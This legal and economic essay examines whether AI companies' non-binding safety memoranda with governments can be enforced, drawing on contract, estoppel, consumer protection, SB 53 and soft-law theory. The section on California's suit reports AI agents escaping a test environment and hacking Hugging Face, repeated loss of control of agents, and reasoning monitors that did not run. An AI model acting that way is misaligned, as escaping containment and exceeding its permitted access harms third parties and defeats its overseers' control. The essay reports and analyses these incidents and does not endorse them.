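The court accepted that a private insurer would have had to pay. But the majority held that anyone who deals with the government takes the risk that an official is exceeding his authority, even if the official doesn't know it. Justice Jackson dissented, pointing out that a farmer who read every government regulation "would never get time to plant any crops".

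AI companies have better lawyers than the farmers did, but they face the same risk. If a CAISI official promised a company that no other agency would see its test results, but a regulation required the official to share them, the company probably couldn't enforce the promise, even if the official made it sincerely.

### Could the government rely on the money it spent?

The doctrine of *estoppel* can stop someone from going back on a promise, even without a contract, if another person has relied on it and would suffer a loss. In *Waltons Stores (Interstate) Ltd. v. Maher* (1988), the High Court of Australia applied it in favour of Mr and Mrs Maher, who had been negotiating to lease a new shop to Waltons, a retailer. The Mahers signed the lease documents in November 1983 and expected Waltons to do the same. Because the shop had to be ready by early February, Mr Maher demolished a building on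 the site and started work on the new one. Waltons was reconsidering its plans for country stores and told its solicitor to go slow. It knew by 10 December that the demolition had begun, but it said nothing to the Mahers until late January, when Mr Maher had already laid more than half of the brickwork.

According to Justice Brennan, a promise outside a contract can have this effect only if the person making it leads the other to believe that it is meant to affect their legal relations, and knows or intends that the other will act on it. But if both sides understand that either can withdraw, doing so is not unfair.

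The Australian government could point to a real loss, the A$2 million. But it could not easily claim to have believed that Anthropic was legally bound, because it had signed a document saying the opposite. It would need an assurance from Anthropic separate from the memorandum. Its case would be much closer to the Mahers' if, for example, Anthropic had told the institute that a binding testing contract was about to be signed, urged it to buy the computers, and then kept quiet for months after changing its mind.

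The claim would face another obstacle in England, where courts have generally allowed this kind of estoppel only as a defence to someone else's claim. Brennan saw no logic in this rule, which Lord Denning had laid down in Combe v Combe.

Even a successful claim might not restart the exchanges. In Brennan's view, a court should enforce the promise only if nothing less will prevent the loss. He saw the remedy as a way to prevent unconscionable conduct by someone who tries to go back on a promise, as the High Court of Australia's *Giumelli v Giumelli* (1999) records. Under this approach, the Australian government would probably get back its A$2 million, less whatever the computers were still worth to it.

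### When the state breaks its word

In some countries, a public body that makes a clear promise may create a *legitimate expectation*, which a court can protect even if there is no contract. This gives companies a possible claim against a state that the state does not have against them.

The leading English case concerned Miss Coughlan, who had been severely disabled in a road accident. Her health authority wanted to close the hospital where she lived, so it persuaded her and seven other patients to move to Mardon House by promising that this would be their home for life. It later decided to close Mardon House too, and the Court of Appeal upheld an order quashing that decision. As Oxford University Press' *Chapter 8 Notes on key cases* explains, a public body acts unlawfully if breaking its promise would be so unfair as to amount to an abuse of power. A sufficiently strong public interest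 can justify breaking the promise, but Legal Action Group's *R v North and East Devon Health Authority ex p Coughlan* notes that the authority had not shown one.

Suppose the British government assures an AI company in writing that it will delete the company's model files within a week of testing, then decides to keep them. The company could ask a court to review that decision. If the company stopped sharing its models, the government could not bring the same kind of claim, because the company is not a public body. In Britain, a memorandum may therefore be easier to enforce against the state than against the company.

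The advantage is probably small in practice. Miss Coughlan had a specific promise about her own home, whereas the British memoranda are mostly about working together. The words "voluntary, not legally binding" would not automatically defeat the company's claim, since this doctrine exists for promises that are not contracts. But they would make it harder for the company to argue that it was entitled to rely on the promise. A minister could also argue that national security justified breaking it.

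The doctrine offers even less protection in Australia. According to AUSPUBLAW's *Refashioning legitimate expectations* (2015), Australian officials need only follow a fair procedure to depart from such an expectation. Even that protection has limits. In *Re Minister for Immigration and Multicultural Affairs; Ex parte Lam* (2003), officials told a man that they would seek information from a third party before deciding whether to cancel his visa, then cancelled it without doing so. The High Court of Australia dismissed his case. An AI company with a similar complaint might get a chance to argue against the government's change of mind, but a court would not prevent the change.

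### Why treaty law does not help

One could argue that international law applies instead, because one party is a state and the other a foreign company. The International Court of Justice dealt with a similar argument in the Anglo-Iranian Oil case of 1952. Iran had nationalised its oil industry the year before, including the business of a British company that had held a concession from the Iranian government since 1933. Britain sued Iran on the company's behalf. Iran had accepted the court's jurisdiction only for disputes about certain treaties, so the court could hear the case only if it concerned a treaty.

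Britain argued that the concession was both a contract with the company and, in effect, a treaty between the two governments, which had settled an earlier dispute through the League of Nations. The court disagreed and found, by nine votes to five, that it had no jurisdiction. The concession was a contract between Iran and a foreign company. Britain had not signed it and had no rights under it.

The same reasoning applies to Australia's memorandum with Anthropic. The United States is not a party to it, so Australia couldn't hold the US government responsible for Anthropic's withdrawal. Australia also couldn't sue Anthropic at the International Court of Justice, which only hears cases between states. The Australian government could have made a contract with Anthropic that sent disputes to arbitration, as states often do with mining companies, but it didn't.

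An agreement between governments would not necessarily be easier to enforce. In May 2026 Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources announced a memorandum with Britain under which the two countries aim to share information on AI risks. Neither country treats such a memorandum as a treaty.

### Which words would change the result?

The Australian government would almost certainly lose if it sued on the present text. Deleting the disclaimer would help, but the judge would still have to find a promise in clauses about what the parties "intend". Replacing "intend" with "will" but keeping the disclaimer would help even less. The government would need several changes at once.

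| Present text | Possible replacement | Effect on the imagined case |
|---|---|---|
| "not intended to have legal effect" | "The parties intend clause 2.1 to be legally binding" | Removes the main obstacle to finding a contract |
| "Technical exchanges and collaborations" | "Anthropic will hold a technical exchange with the institute every three months" | The judge can tell whether Anthropic broke the promise |
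| No notice period | "Either party may leave on six months' notice" | Stopping without notice is a breach, but Anthropic can still leave |
| No clear exchange of promises | Both parties sign the document as a deed | The government no longer has to prove consideration |

With this wording, the government would probably win, but it might not get much. The usual remedy for breach of contract is damages, and two missed meetings are hard to value in money. The government could claim the money it had wasted on computers, but Anthropic would reply that it could have lawfully left after six months anyway. The Walfords claimed about £1 million but ended up with only £700, for the costs they had wasted because of what the sellers had told them.

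A court can also order a party to do what it promised. This works fairly well for a sale of land, because the judge can order the seller to sign the papers and hand over the property, but it would work less well for technical exchanges. Anthropic could obey the order by sending a junior employee with some slides, and the government would have to return to court to argue about whether that was enough. An order to provide a named model by a certain date would be easier to enforce.

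A promise not to do something might be even easier to enforce. Lord Ackner thought a seller could bind himself not to deal with other buyers for a fixed period, even though a promise to keep negotiating was too vague. Similarly, a company could promise not to release a model until the institute has had access to it for 30 days. A judge could tell whether the company had broken that promise by comparing two dates, and could forbid the release without supervising any cooperation.

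The order would have to come quickly. The disputes over the Nowra shop, the photographic business and the Tribune loan each took four to five years from the broken promise to the judgment cited here, and an AI model might be obsolete by then. To stop a release, a government would need a temporary order, which a judge can make within days. It would have to persuade the judge that it had a serious case before the court had heard all the evidence.

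## Can other laws turn a voluntary promise into a duty?

A company that breaks an unenforceable promise may still have broken a law outside contract law. If it tells customers that it monitors all its tests when it doesn't, it has misled them, even if it had no duty to monitor. So although the Australian government would probably lose a contract claim against Anthropic for ending their technical exchanges, Australia's consumer regulator might have a claim over what Anthropic told the public about those exchanges.

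| Law | Trigger | Who can sue | Penalty | Use so far against AI companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act, section 5 | A statement likely to mislead consumers about something that matters to them | The FTC | Usually an order, then fines for breaking it | Investigation of Anthropic and OpenAI |
| California's Unfair Competition Law | An unfair, unlawful or fraudulent business practice | Public lawyers; people who lost money or property | $2,500 per violation; court orders | Suit against OpenAI, November 2026 |
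| Australian Consumer Law | Misleading conduct in trade or commerce | The regulator; anyone who suffers a loss | Damages; A$50 million or more for some false claims | Suit against Microsoft over the price of its AI assistant, 2025 |
| US securities law | A false statement that matters to investors | The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC); investors | Fines; investors' losses | Small cases about exaggerated uses of AI |
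| California's SB 53 | Breaking one's own safety framework | The state's attorney general | Up to $1 million per violation | An allegation that OpenAI disputes |
| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same | The state's attorney general | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | Not yet in force |
| EU AI Act | Breach of the Act's duties | The European Commission | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Fines possible since August 2026 |
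| Public contracts | Breach, or a false claim for payment | The government; in the US, also whistleblowers on its behalf | Damages; triple the loss for false claims | Closest cases concern cybersecurity |

### Misleading the public

Section 5 of the FTC Act bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". The FTC treats a statement as deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that would affect their choices. The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive.

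The FTC built much of American privacy law on this rule. Congress had passed no general privacy statute, so the agency compared companies' privacy policies with what they did. Snapchat had told users that their photos would disappear, although recipients could easily keep them. It settled in 2014 without a fine and accepted 20 years of outside privacy checks. Facebook had settled similar charges in 2012, and in 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion because, according to the FTC, it had broken the order from the first case. A first offence therefore usually leads to an order, and very large fines come later, if at all.

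A safety framework is much like a privacy policy, in that a company writes and publishes it hoping to reassure customers. The FTC has also used section 5 against safety claims about AI. In 2024 it accused Evolv, which sells AI weapons scanners to schools, of exaggerating what the scanners could detect. Evolv settled and had to let some schools cancel their contracts.

In October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Each subpoena runs to more than 50 pages and covers security incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing materials, according to an Axios report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026). The request for marketing materials suggests that the FTC wants to compare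 what the companies told customers with what they did. But a subpoena is a demand for evidence and not an accusation of wrongdoing.

Australian law is in some ways better suited to promises. Section 18 of the Australian Consumer Law bans misleading conduct in trade or commerce, again without requiring proof of intent. Under a separate section, a company's statement about the future is misleading if the company had no reasonable grounds for making it, and the company must produce evidence of those grounds.

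Deception law punishes false statements, and a broken promise is not always a false statement. If Anthropic had made no plans for the joint evaluations when it announced them in Australia, the regulator could have a good case, provided the announcement was part of the company's trade. If Anthropic took part for a year and then lost interest, the case would be much weaker, because the announcement was honest at the time. The regulator would need a later false statement, such as a web page that still described the evaluations as under way, and Anthropic could avoid making one by updating the page.

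### California's suit over the Hugging Face attack

The most important test so far began on 16 November 2026, when California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. In July, AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack lasted about two and a half days and that OpenAI learned of it only when Hugging Face got in touch days later.

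Part of the case rests on OpenAI's voluntary public assurances that it monitored its models closely and tested them in secure environments. California alleges that these statements were misleading and that OpenAI broke its own internal policies. There is some evidence for this. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of OpenAI's restructuring, points to the company's acknowledgement that the monitors that read its models' reasoning "did not run on the evaluations in this incident". The state would still have to show that OpenAI's public statements led people to expect monitoring of this kind of test.

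That claim rests on California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unfair, unlawful or fraudulent business practices (Lecher, 2026, *‘Autonomous’ Hacking of Hugging Face Prompts CA to Sue OpenAI*). California also accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance, a claim that doesn't require a promise. The state seeks a court order, the surrender of profits and $2,500 per violation (Stanciuc, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*).

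The size of the penalty depends on how the judge counts violations. OpenAI told the attorney general that it had lost control of agents in testing more than 80 times. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation, the maximum penalty would be $200,000, a small sum for OpenAI. But in a case about pelvic mesh implants, California judges counted each piece of misleading marketing material separately and made Johnson & Johnson pay about $302 million. If a judge counted OpenAI's assurances to the public the same way, they could cost it far more than the incidents.

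OpenAI's spokesman replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified, as The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports. This reply might help the company show that its precautions were normal for the industry, but it doesn't really answer the allegation that its statements were false.

A nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), had already sued OpenAI in September under the same law. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) describes a claim that is based on California's computer crime statute and doesn't require a broken promise. LASST also relies on a state law, in force since January, that bars developers from using the defense that their AI acted autonomously. The claim's weak point is that a private plaintiff must show a loss of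 its own. LASST cites the dozens of hours its staff spent briefing people about the attack, but a judge may well decide that this isn't enough. Hugging Face could prove a loss much more easily, but it had not sued.

Florida sued OpenAI before either of them. In June its attorney general accused the company under the state's deception statute of hiding ChatGPT's risks from customers (*Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*). In September he asked for a temporary order to stop OpenAI from developing models without independent oversight. Such an order would go well beyond anything the company has promised in a published memorandum.

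### Misleading investors

American securities law bans false statements that matter to people buying or selling shares. The SEC can sue, and so can investors who lost money. Boeing paid $200 million in 2022 to settle SEC charges that it had misled investors about the safety of the 737 MAX after two of the planes crashed. A listed AI company that falsely told shareholders it had tested a dangerous model could face a similar case.

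Microsoft and Alphabet, Google's parent company, are already publicly traded. Not For Private Gain notes that OpenAI reportedly plans to sell shares to the public in 2027 or sooner. The ban also covers private share sales, so staying off the stock exchange doesn't exempt a company. But the SEC's AI cases have mostly been small. In 2024, two investment advisers paid a combined $400,000 for exaggerating their use of AI.

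Investors find it harder to win suits over general statements. In 2019 a federal appeals court rejected a case against Cigna, a health insurer, over its assurances about integrity and compliance with the law, because it thought no reasonable investor would rely on such generic statements. A suit over a developer's statement that it is "committed to safety" would probably fail for the same reason. Most safety commitments are also plans, and listed companies have some protection from private suits over plans and forecasts if they attach proper warnings.

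Private suits also depend on a fall in the share price. If a company quietly skips a test and nothing goes wrong, investors have no loss to sue over.

### Laws that hold a company to its own framework

Of these laws, California's SB 53 most directly turns a company's own words into a duty. In force since January 2026, it requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Under *Cal. Business and Professions Code § 22757.15* (2026), a developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework" faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, even if no one shows that it misled a customer or caused a loss.

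The law is weaker than the version its sponsors first proposed. According to a California Assembly analysis, legislators cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and excused false statements that a company made reasonably and in good faith. Only the attorney general can sue. The law's definition of catastrophic risk sets the threshold at death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, which excludes much of what people would ordinarily call an AI accident.

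In an early accusation in February 2026, a watchdog group claimed that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, and OpenAI denied the claim, according to Fortune's *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim* (2026). The watchdog could complain in public but could not sue the company under SB 53.

The front page of California's complaint over the Hugging Face attack cites the Unfair Competition Law and a nuisance statute, but not SB 53. This may be because OpenAI has two frameworks. In May, about six weeks before the attack, it published its *Frontier Governance Framework* as its official framework under SB 53. Not For Private Gain observes that this document mostly covers models released to outside users, whereas the older Preparedness Framework also covers models used internally. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were running on unreleased models, which the official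 framework may not cover. If this is the explanation, a general law against unfair business practices was more useful to the state than the statute designed for safety frameworks.

New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. It follows the Californian model fairly closely, requiring developers to publish a framework and obey it, but its penalties rise to $3 million for repeat violations. Developers will have to report serious incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California.

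Both laws could be vulnerable to free-speech challenges. xAI is challenging a different California statute, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, arguing that the state is forcing it to speak. A district court refused to suspend the statute, and xAI appealed, according to the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project's *xAI LLC v. Bonta* (2026). LASST, which filed a brief supporting the state, expects the appeal to directly affect SB 53 and the RAISE Act. A victory for xAI would affect deception law less, because the US Constitution does not protect misleading advertising.

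### The European code

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign it. But the code explains how to meet duties in the AI Act, which apply to everyone who sells general-purpose models in the EU. Developers of the most capable models must evaluate them, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. A company that signs can cite the code as evidence that it complies, while Meta has to show compliance in some other way.

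The Commission cannot fine a company merely for breaking the code. It has to prove a breach of the Act itself. Signing still has legal effects, because the Commission must consider a company's commitments under the code when it sets a fine. If the Commission finds a serious systemic risk and the developer offers to reduce it, the Act also lets the Commission make that new promise binding by decision.

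A company that leaves the European code still has all its duties under the EU AI Act, but it loses an easy way to show that it meets them. British and Australian ministers have no equivalent law to rely on. If OpenAI stopped cooperating with the British institute, no statute would back up its memorandum.

### Contracts alongside a memorandum

A government that buys AI can put safety terms in the purchase contract. It might require the supplier to report serious incidents within three days, or to let officials test each new version before civil servants use it. If the supplier broke these terms, the government could claim damages or end the contract, without the doubts a memorandum raises about whether the parties intended to be legally bound.

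In the United States, a supplier that lies about its compliance to get paid may also owe three times the government's loss under the False Claims Act. A whistleblower can bring the case and keep part of the money. Aerojet Rocketdyne, a maker of rocket engines, paid $9 million in 2022 to settle a former employee's claim that it had misrepresented its cybersecurity to federal agencies. An engineer who knew that an AI company had skipped a test its contract required could bring a similar case. This would help officials check compliance, since employees know things that officials don't.

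A purchase contract normally covers only what the government is buying. A department that pays for a chatbot has little reason to demand a say over an experimental model in the developer's own data centre, and the developer could refuse to sell on those terms. The British and Australian memoranda don't create a purchase contract.

Research agreements are closer to the subject of the memoranda, since a binding contract to test one model can cover dates, security and who sees the results. The confidentiality deed that Australian officials circulated in March 2026 would also have been binding, but such a deed mainly protects the company's secrets and wouldn't oblige Anthropic to hand over anything.

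California has obtained much stronger commitments from OpenAI in a document also called a memorandum of understanding. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and state law gives the attorney general the job of protecting charitable assets, so OpenAI needed him not to object to its restructuring in 2025. In the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), he agreed not to object in return for commitments. The nonprofit's safety committee can halt the release of a model, even one within OpenAI's own risk thresholds. The new company's directors may consider only its mission, not shareholders' profits, when they decide on safety and security. OpenAI must also give the attorney general 21 days' notice before certain changes of control.

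This memorandum has no clause disclaiming legal effect. It names the San Francisco Superior Court as the venue for disputes, and neither side can end it without the other's written consent. The two sides also clearly exchange promises, which should satisfy the contract doctrines that would probably defeat a claim by the Australian government.

The safety committee has made some use of its power. According to Not For Private Gain, the committee's chair testified that it had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed. As of September 2026, OpenAI had still not appointed the second nonprofit-only director that the memorandum required by late October. The memorandum does much more to establish who is in charge of safety than what they must do. The committee can stop a release, but the memorandum sets no minimum standard for sealing off a test and didn't prevent the Hugging Face attack. Few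 other governments could copy the arrangement, because most AI companies are not controlled by a charity.

### Vague promises and cautious lawyers

All these laws work best on specific statements. Under an EU directive on unfair commercial practices, a trader that claims to follow a code of conduct and then breaks it can be guilty of misleading consumers, but only if the commitment was firm, verifiable and "not aspirational". Much of the language in the AI memoranda would fail this test, including the clauses in which Anthropic and Cohere talk only of exploring research with others. Either company could briefly look into such research, decide against it, and have said nothing false. To prove deception, a regulator would need something like an internal email showing that the company never meant to explore anything.

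A company can also reduce its liability by promising less. OpenAI's two frameworks are the best available evidence that this happens. OpenAI describes its *Frontier Governance Framework* as meeting "baseline legal requirements". Not For Private Gain lists commitments that appear in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework but not in the governance framework, including a commitment to stop further development of a model that reaches a critical level of capability. On outside testing, the governance framework says only that OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input".

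OpenAI can reasonably reply that the Preparedness Framework is still the foundation of its approach, including practices that "go beyond current legal requirements" (OpenAI, 2026). It would be hard to expect a company to expose itself voluntarily to fines over promises that its rivals never made. The older document also remains public, so if OpenAI claims to follow it and doesn't, deception law may still apply even where SB 53 does not. Still, the company seems to have moved its more ambitious promises away from the law with the clearest penalty. This is only one company, and its critics made the comparison, but its competitors presumably know the statute too and could do the same.

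Lawmakers can limit this by deciding what the promise must cover. SB 53 partly does this by requiring frameworks to address certain topics, such as cybersecurity and the risks of using models internally. But the company still chooses its own thresholds, and it can loosen the framework later if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. The European approach gives developers less discretion, because a developer that signs nothing still has to evaluate its most capable models and reduce the risks they pose.

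## Why would a company keep a promise that no court can enforce?

Governments often make promises to each other that no court could enforce. *The Rise of Nonbinding International Agreements* (Bradley, Goldsmith and Hathaway, 2022) examines more than 3,000 such agreements made by the United States alone. Most theories of soft law therefore try to explain how states behave, and some of their reasoning doesn't apply when one party is a company. Economists have studied companies' promises more directly, mostly those about pollution.

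### Why states choose informal agreements

A treaty makes a promise more believable because the state stakes its reputation on keeping it. Lipson (1991) argues in *Why are some international agreements informal?* that governments choose informal agreements partly because they stake less of their reputation on them. These agreements are also quicker to conclude and easier to revise or abandon. States sometimes use them for serious matters, as the United States and the Soviet Union did to settle the Cuban missile crisis.

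The AI memoranda fit Lipson's account only in part. Ministers and chief executives announce them to the press, so the company pledges publicly, but the wording lets it say later that it promised little. The American testing agreements, whose texts remain unpublished, fit the account better.

Guzman and Meyer (2010), in *International Soft Law*, ask why two governments would negotiate and sign an agreement, then declare that it doesn't bind them. Sometimes neither side has any reason to break it. For example, competition regulators in different countries sign memoranda about sharing information and would gain little by ignoring them. The same might be true of a plan to develop common testing standards for AI.

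When the parties do have a reason to cheat, they may want to limit the harm from a breach. A company that breaks a contract pays damages, so the other party gains what the company loses. But when a state breaks a treaty, it loses some of its reputation, and the other state gains nothing from that. A treaty deters more breaches than a soft agreement, but each breach does more total harm to the two states. If they expect enough breaches even under a treaty, they may do better with soft law.

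This is a poor explanation for a memorandum with a company, because the parties could have written a contract and let a court award damages for a breach. Guzman and Meyer themselves say it would be surprising to see General Motors deal with its major suppliers through an unenforceable document.

Their argument about changing circumstances applies better to AI. Soft law lowers the penalty for departing from a rule, which makes it easier to replace a rule that has stopped working. A testing procedure that suited the models of February 2025 could be useless by December 2026. But the lower penalty also helps a party that just wants to escape its obligations. If a developer stopped handing over models with their safeguards removed and said the procedure was out of date, officials might not know whether to believe it.

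### Scoring one of the promises

*The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) scores international agreements on obligation, precision and delegation. The same method works for the most concrete published safety promise, Google DeepMind's offer of "priority technical access" to the British institute.

| Dimension | What earns a high score | Google DeepMind's promise | Score |
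|---|---|---|---|
| Obligation | The parties are legally bound | "voluntary, not legally binding" | Low |
| Precision | The text clearly defines what each party must do | No definition of "priority", no dates, no number of days | Low |
| Delegation | A third party can interpret the rules and settle disputes | The institute can test models, but nobody can rule on a breach | Low |

With three low scores, the promise belongs in the bottom row of Abbott and colleagues' table, along with the Group of 7 and Cold War spheres of influence. One could argue for a medium score on precision, since an outright refusal of access would clearly break the promise.

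The parties could raise the scores for precision and delegation without changing the disclaimer. If Google DeepMind promised access 30 days before each release, the clause would be as precise as the Helsinki Final Act, the non-binding 1975 accord on security and human rights in Europe. If the parties let an outside body decide whether the company had kept its promise, the score for delegation would rise too. But a low score doesn't mean that the company will break its promise. Abbott and colleagues deliberately left compliance out of their definition so that researchers could test whether it rises with the scores.

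Raustiala (2005), in *Form and Substance in International Agreements*, separates whether an agreement is legally binding, which is a yes-or-no matter, from how much it demands and how closely anyone reviews performance, which are matters of degree. According to Guzman and Meyer, he thinks a state should therefore be able to get larger concessions in exchange for agreeing to make a deal non-binding.

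Britain and Australia don't seem to have got much in return for accepting non-binding memoranda, which require little and provide for no review. Perhaps the companies would have refused anything more, even in a non-binding document. The governments may also not have pressed very hard, given how much they wanted the investment.

### Reputation, reciprocity and retaliation

Guzman and Meyer think states keep their agreements because of reputation, reciprocity and retaliation. All three can also affect a company, but in different ways.

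An AI company may keep a promise that no court can enforce because breaking it could damage the company's reputation. A state has thousands of commitments, so breaking one rarely ruins its reputation, but an AI company has made far fewer promises about safety, and people who learn that it broke one may well doubt the others. Its customers and employees can also leave more easily than a country's citizens can. *Self-Enforcing Voluntary Agreements and Environmental Reputation* (Cavaliere, 1999) models a monopolist whose customers can't easily judge how green its products are. The monopolist lets quality slip if it deals with customers only once, but it may keep quality up to build a reputation if it deals with them repeatedly.

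Customers would find it even harder to judge whether a company had kept a promise to a safety institute. They might never hear of a breach, because the British government doesn't routinely say which models it has tested. Officials may also hesitate to embarrass a company whose investment they want. If they did complain, the company could deny the breach, and no neutral body would decide who was right.

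Reciprocity can work well between states even when neither is legally bound. President Carter signed the SALT II treaty on nuclear weapons in 1979, but the United States never ratified it. President Reagan said the country would respect the treaty's limits as long as the Soviet Union did, and both countries kept to them for several years. Each knew that the other could respond to a breach by building more weapons.

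A safety institute has no comparable response. If Google DeepMind stopped sharing its models, refusing to test them would do little to punish the company. The institute could withhold its expertise and findings, but this matters only if the company values them. An institute therefore has much more leverage if it regularly finds faults that the company's own staff have missed.

Governments could also offer companies more in return. According to Innes and Sam (2008), the US Environmental Protection Agency gave firms in its Performance Track programme more flexible air permits, faster reviews of water permits and less frequent reporting. The agency could take these benefits away from a firm that stopped cooperating. Australia has given up that option in its memorandum with Anthropic, which rules out preferential treatment in regulatory decisions.

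Retaliation between states usually hurts both. A tariff, for instance, raises prices in the country that imposes it. A state has more power over a company than over another state, because it can tax the company or refuse to buy from it. The company can still respond by building its data centres elsewhere. The state can also make the promise compulsory by law, but this takes time and punishes companies that kept their promise as well as the one that broke it.

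### How much will a company concede to avoid a law?

The threat of a law can also persuade a company to make a promise in the first place. Delmas and Terlaak (2001), in *A Framework for Analyzing Environmental Voluntary Agreements*, note that firms use such agreements to reduce their regulatory burden and to show customers that they behave responsibly. Regulators hope the agreements will protect the environment more cheaply and with less conflict.

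Segerson and Miceli (1997), in *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection*, model a firm that expects legislation if it refuses a deal. SRCC's *Voluntary Environmental Actions*, a set of lecture notes, works through a game of this kind. A regulator offers the firm an agreement, and if the firm rejects it, the legislature may or may not pass a law. Obeying the law would cost more per unit of pollution removed, because the firm would have less freedom to choose its methods. The firm therefore accepts if the cost of the agreement is no more than the cost of the law multiplied by the chance that the law passes.

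Suppose that a law would require 60 days of government testing before each release of an AI model, and that each day would cost the developer $4 million. Under a voluntary agreement, the developer could fit the tests around its own work, so each day would cost only $3 million. These numbers are invented. If *r* is the chance of a law, the developer accepts *d* days of voluntary testing when

3*d* ≤ *r* × 4 × 60

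It will therefore accept at most 80*r* days. If officials care only about the expected number of days and value each day equally, the government will reject any offer below 60*r* days, because relying on the law would give it more days on average.

| Chance of a law | Developer's expected cost if it refuses | Fewest days the government accepts | Most days the developer accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
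| 0% | $0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25% | $60 million | 15 | 20 |
| 50% | $120 million | 30 | 40 |
| 75% | $180 million | 45 | 60 |

If there is any real chance of a law, some agreement is better for both sides than none, as Segerson and Miceli also find for a single firm. They also find that a stronger threat generally leads to a larger concession. In this example, if the chance of a law is 75%, a skilful negotiator could get all 60 days by agreement, but a poor one might get only 45. The British AI minister made a fairly mild threat of this kind by warning that regulation might follow if voluntary testing failed.

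A company may have reasons to act even without a threat. *Mandatory vs. Voluntary Approaches to Food Safety* (Segerson, 1998) shows that a food producer with no threat or subsidy will take precautions if the gains in sales and goodwill, plus the fall in its expected losses from contamination, exceed the cost. The market can sometimes provide this incentive because the people who eat the food are customers and can switch brands. It works less well when the harm falls on third parties. For example, Hugging Face could not have avoided the July 2026 attack by buying its AI from a company other than OpenAI.

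The threat may also work less well on a whole industry than on one firm. If OpenAI and Anthropic persuade a government not to legislate by cooperating, Meta benefits too, even if it has conceded nothing. Segerson and Miceli find that this temptation to free-ride can make a voluntary agreement less likely. A government could reduce the problem by insisting that every large developer sign, but then a single company could block the agreement by refusing.

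This model explains why companies sign agreements better than it explains why they keep them. In the lecture notes' game, a firm that accepts an agreement carries it out. Real firms may not, and Xepapadeas (2004) warns that a voluntary agreement can fail because the firms that signed it don't comply.

### When is it worth keeping the promise?

Economists usually treat compliance with a regulation as a gamble, as Heyes (1998) explains. A firm weighs the cost of complying against the penalty for a breach and the chance that someone detects it. A voluntary promise carries no fine, but the company may have other things to lose. A simple rule is that it keeps the promise when

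*C* < *p*(*R* + *T* + *F*)

Here *C* is the cost of keeping the promise and *p* is the chance that a breach is seen. *R* is the value of the reputation lost, *T* the cost of any regulation the breach provokes, and *F* the value of the future cooperation lost.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a company has promised to delay a new model while an institute tests it, and the delay would cost $200 million. If the company were caught breaking the promise, it would lose $400 million: $100 million from damage to its reputation, $250 million from new regulation and $50 million from lost cooperation. If the chance of being caught is 0.3, the expected loss is $120 million, which is less than the cost of the delay, so the company saves money by breaking the promise. At 0.6, the expected loss is $240 million, so it saves money by keeping the promise. The expected loss equals the cost of the delay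 when the chance of being caught is 0.5.

To change the company's decision, a government could therefore try to make breaches easier to see. The published memoranda are weak here because they include no way to check for breaches. Guzman finds it puzzling that states also leave monitoring and dispute resolution out of their agreements, since leaving them out makes their promises less credible. The government could also make the promise cheaper to keep. If the institute worked faster and the delay cost only $100 million, the company would keep its promise even at 0.3.

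Monitoring can't always make up for a weak threat. If the company stopped believing that a breach would lead to regulation, it would have only $150 million to lose. It would then break a promise that required a $200 million delay, even if it were certain to be caught.

The chance of being caught also depends on the kind of breach. The institute will notice if a company releases a model without giving it to the institute, but it may never find out if the company hands over a slightly weaker version than the one it plans to sell.

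Keeping the promise can become more expensive after the company signs. A delay that was expected to cost little might cost $500 million once a rival announces a better model. In this example, that is more than the company would lose by breaking its promise, so it would break it no matter how closely the government watched. A binding contract would be most useful then, because a court could increase the company's losses or forbid the release.

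The rule assumes that a company can estimate these numbers and acts on them. In practice, its executives would be guessing, and they may disagree. Some may also want to keep the promise because they think the testing is the right thing to do.

### Do companies promise only what is cheap?

Testing can also benefit the company, so *C* should be the cost minus those benefits. If the testers find faults that the company would want to fix anyway, *C* may be zero or negative, and the company will keep its promise even if no one checks. Sceptics suspect most voluntary commitments are like this, because companies choose what to promise.

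A company may keep an unenforceable promise because the promise requires little change. SRCC notes that the cleanest firms are the most likely to join voluntary environmental programmes, which may therefore achieve nothing. Raustiala similarly argues that states are less likely to join an agreement that would require them to change a lot. The AI memoranda fit this pattern, since Google DeepMind had already been working with the British institute for two years when it signed. Even perfect compliance would therefore be weak evidence of what the company would do if the promise became harder to keep.

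Promises that are easy to keep could even do harm. SRCC also describes firms that take voluntary action to put off a law. If ministers decide because of a memorandum that they don't need to legislate, *T* falls, and the company has less reason to keep any harder promises it has made.

Defenders of soft law reply that a promise can change the people who make it. Emens (2025) looks at contracts that nobody is likely to enforce and draws on the question-behaviour effect, the psychological finding that asking people whether they will do something can make them more likely to do it. Negotiating a detailed memorandum might work similarly by making a company decide who will hand over the model and when. The existing memoranda are too vague to require many such decisions, and an effect on individuals may not last in a company whose staff keep changing.

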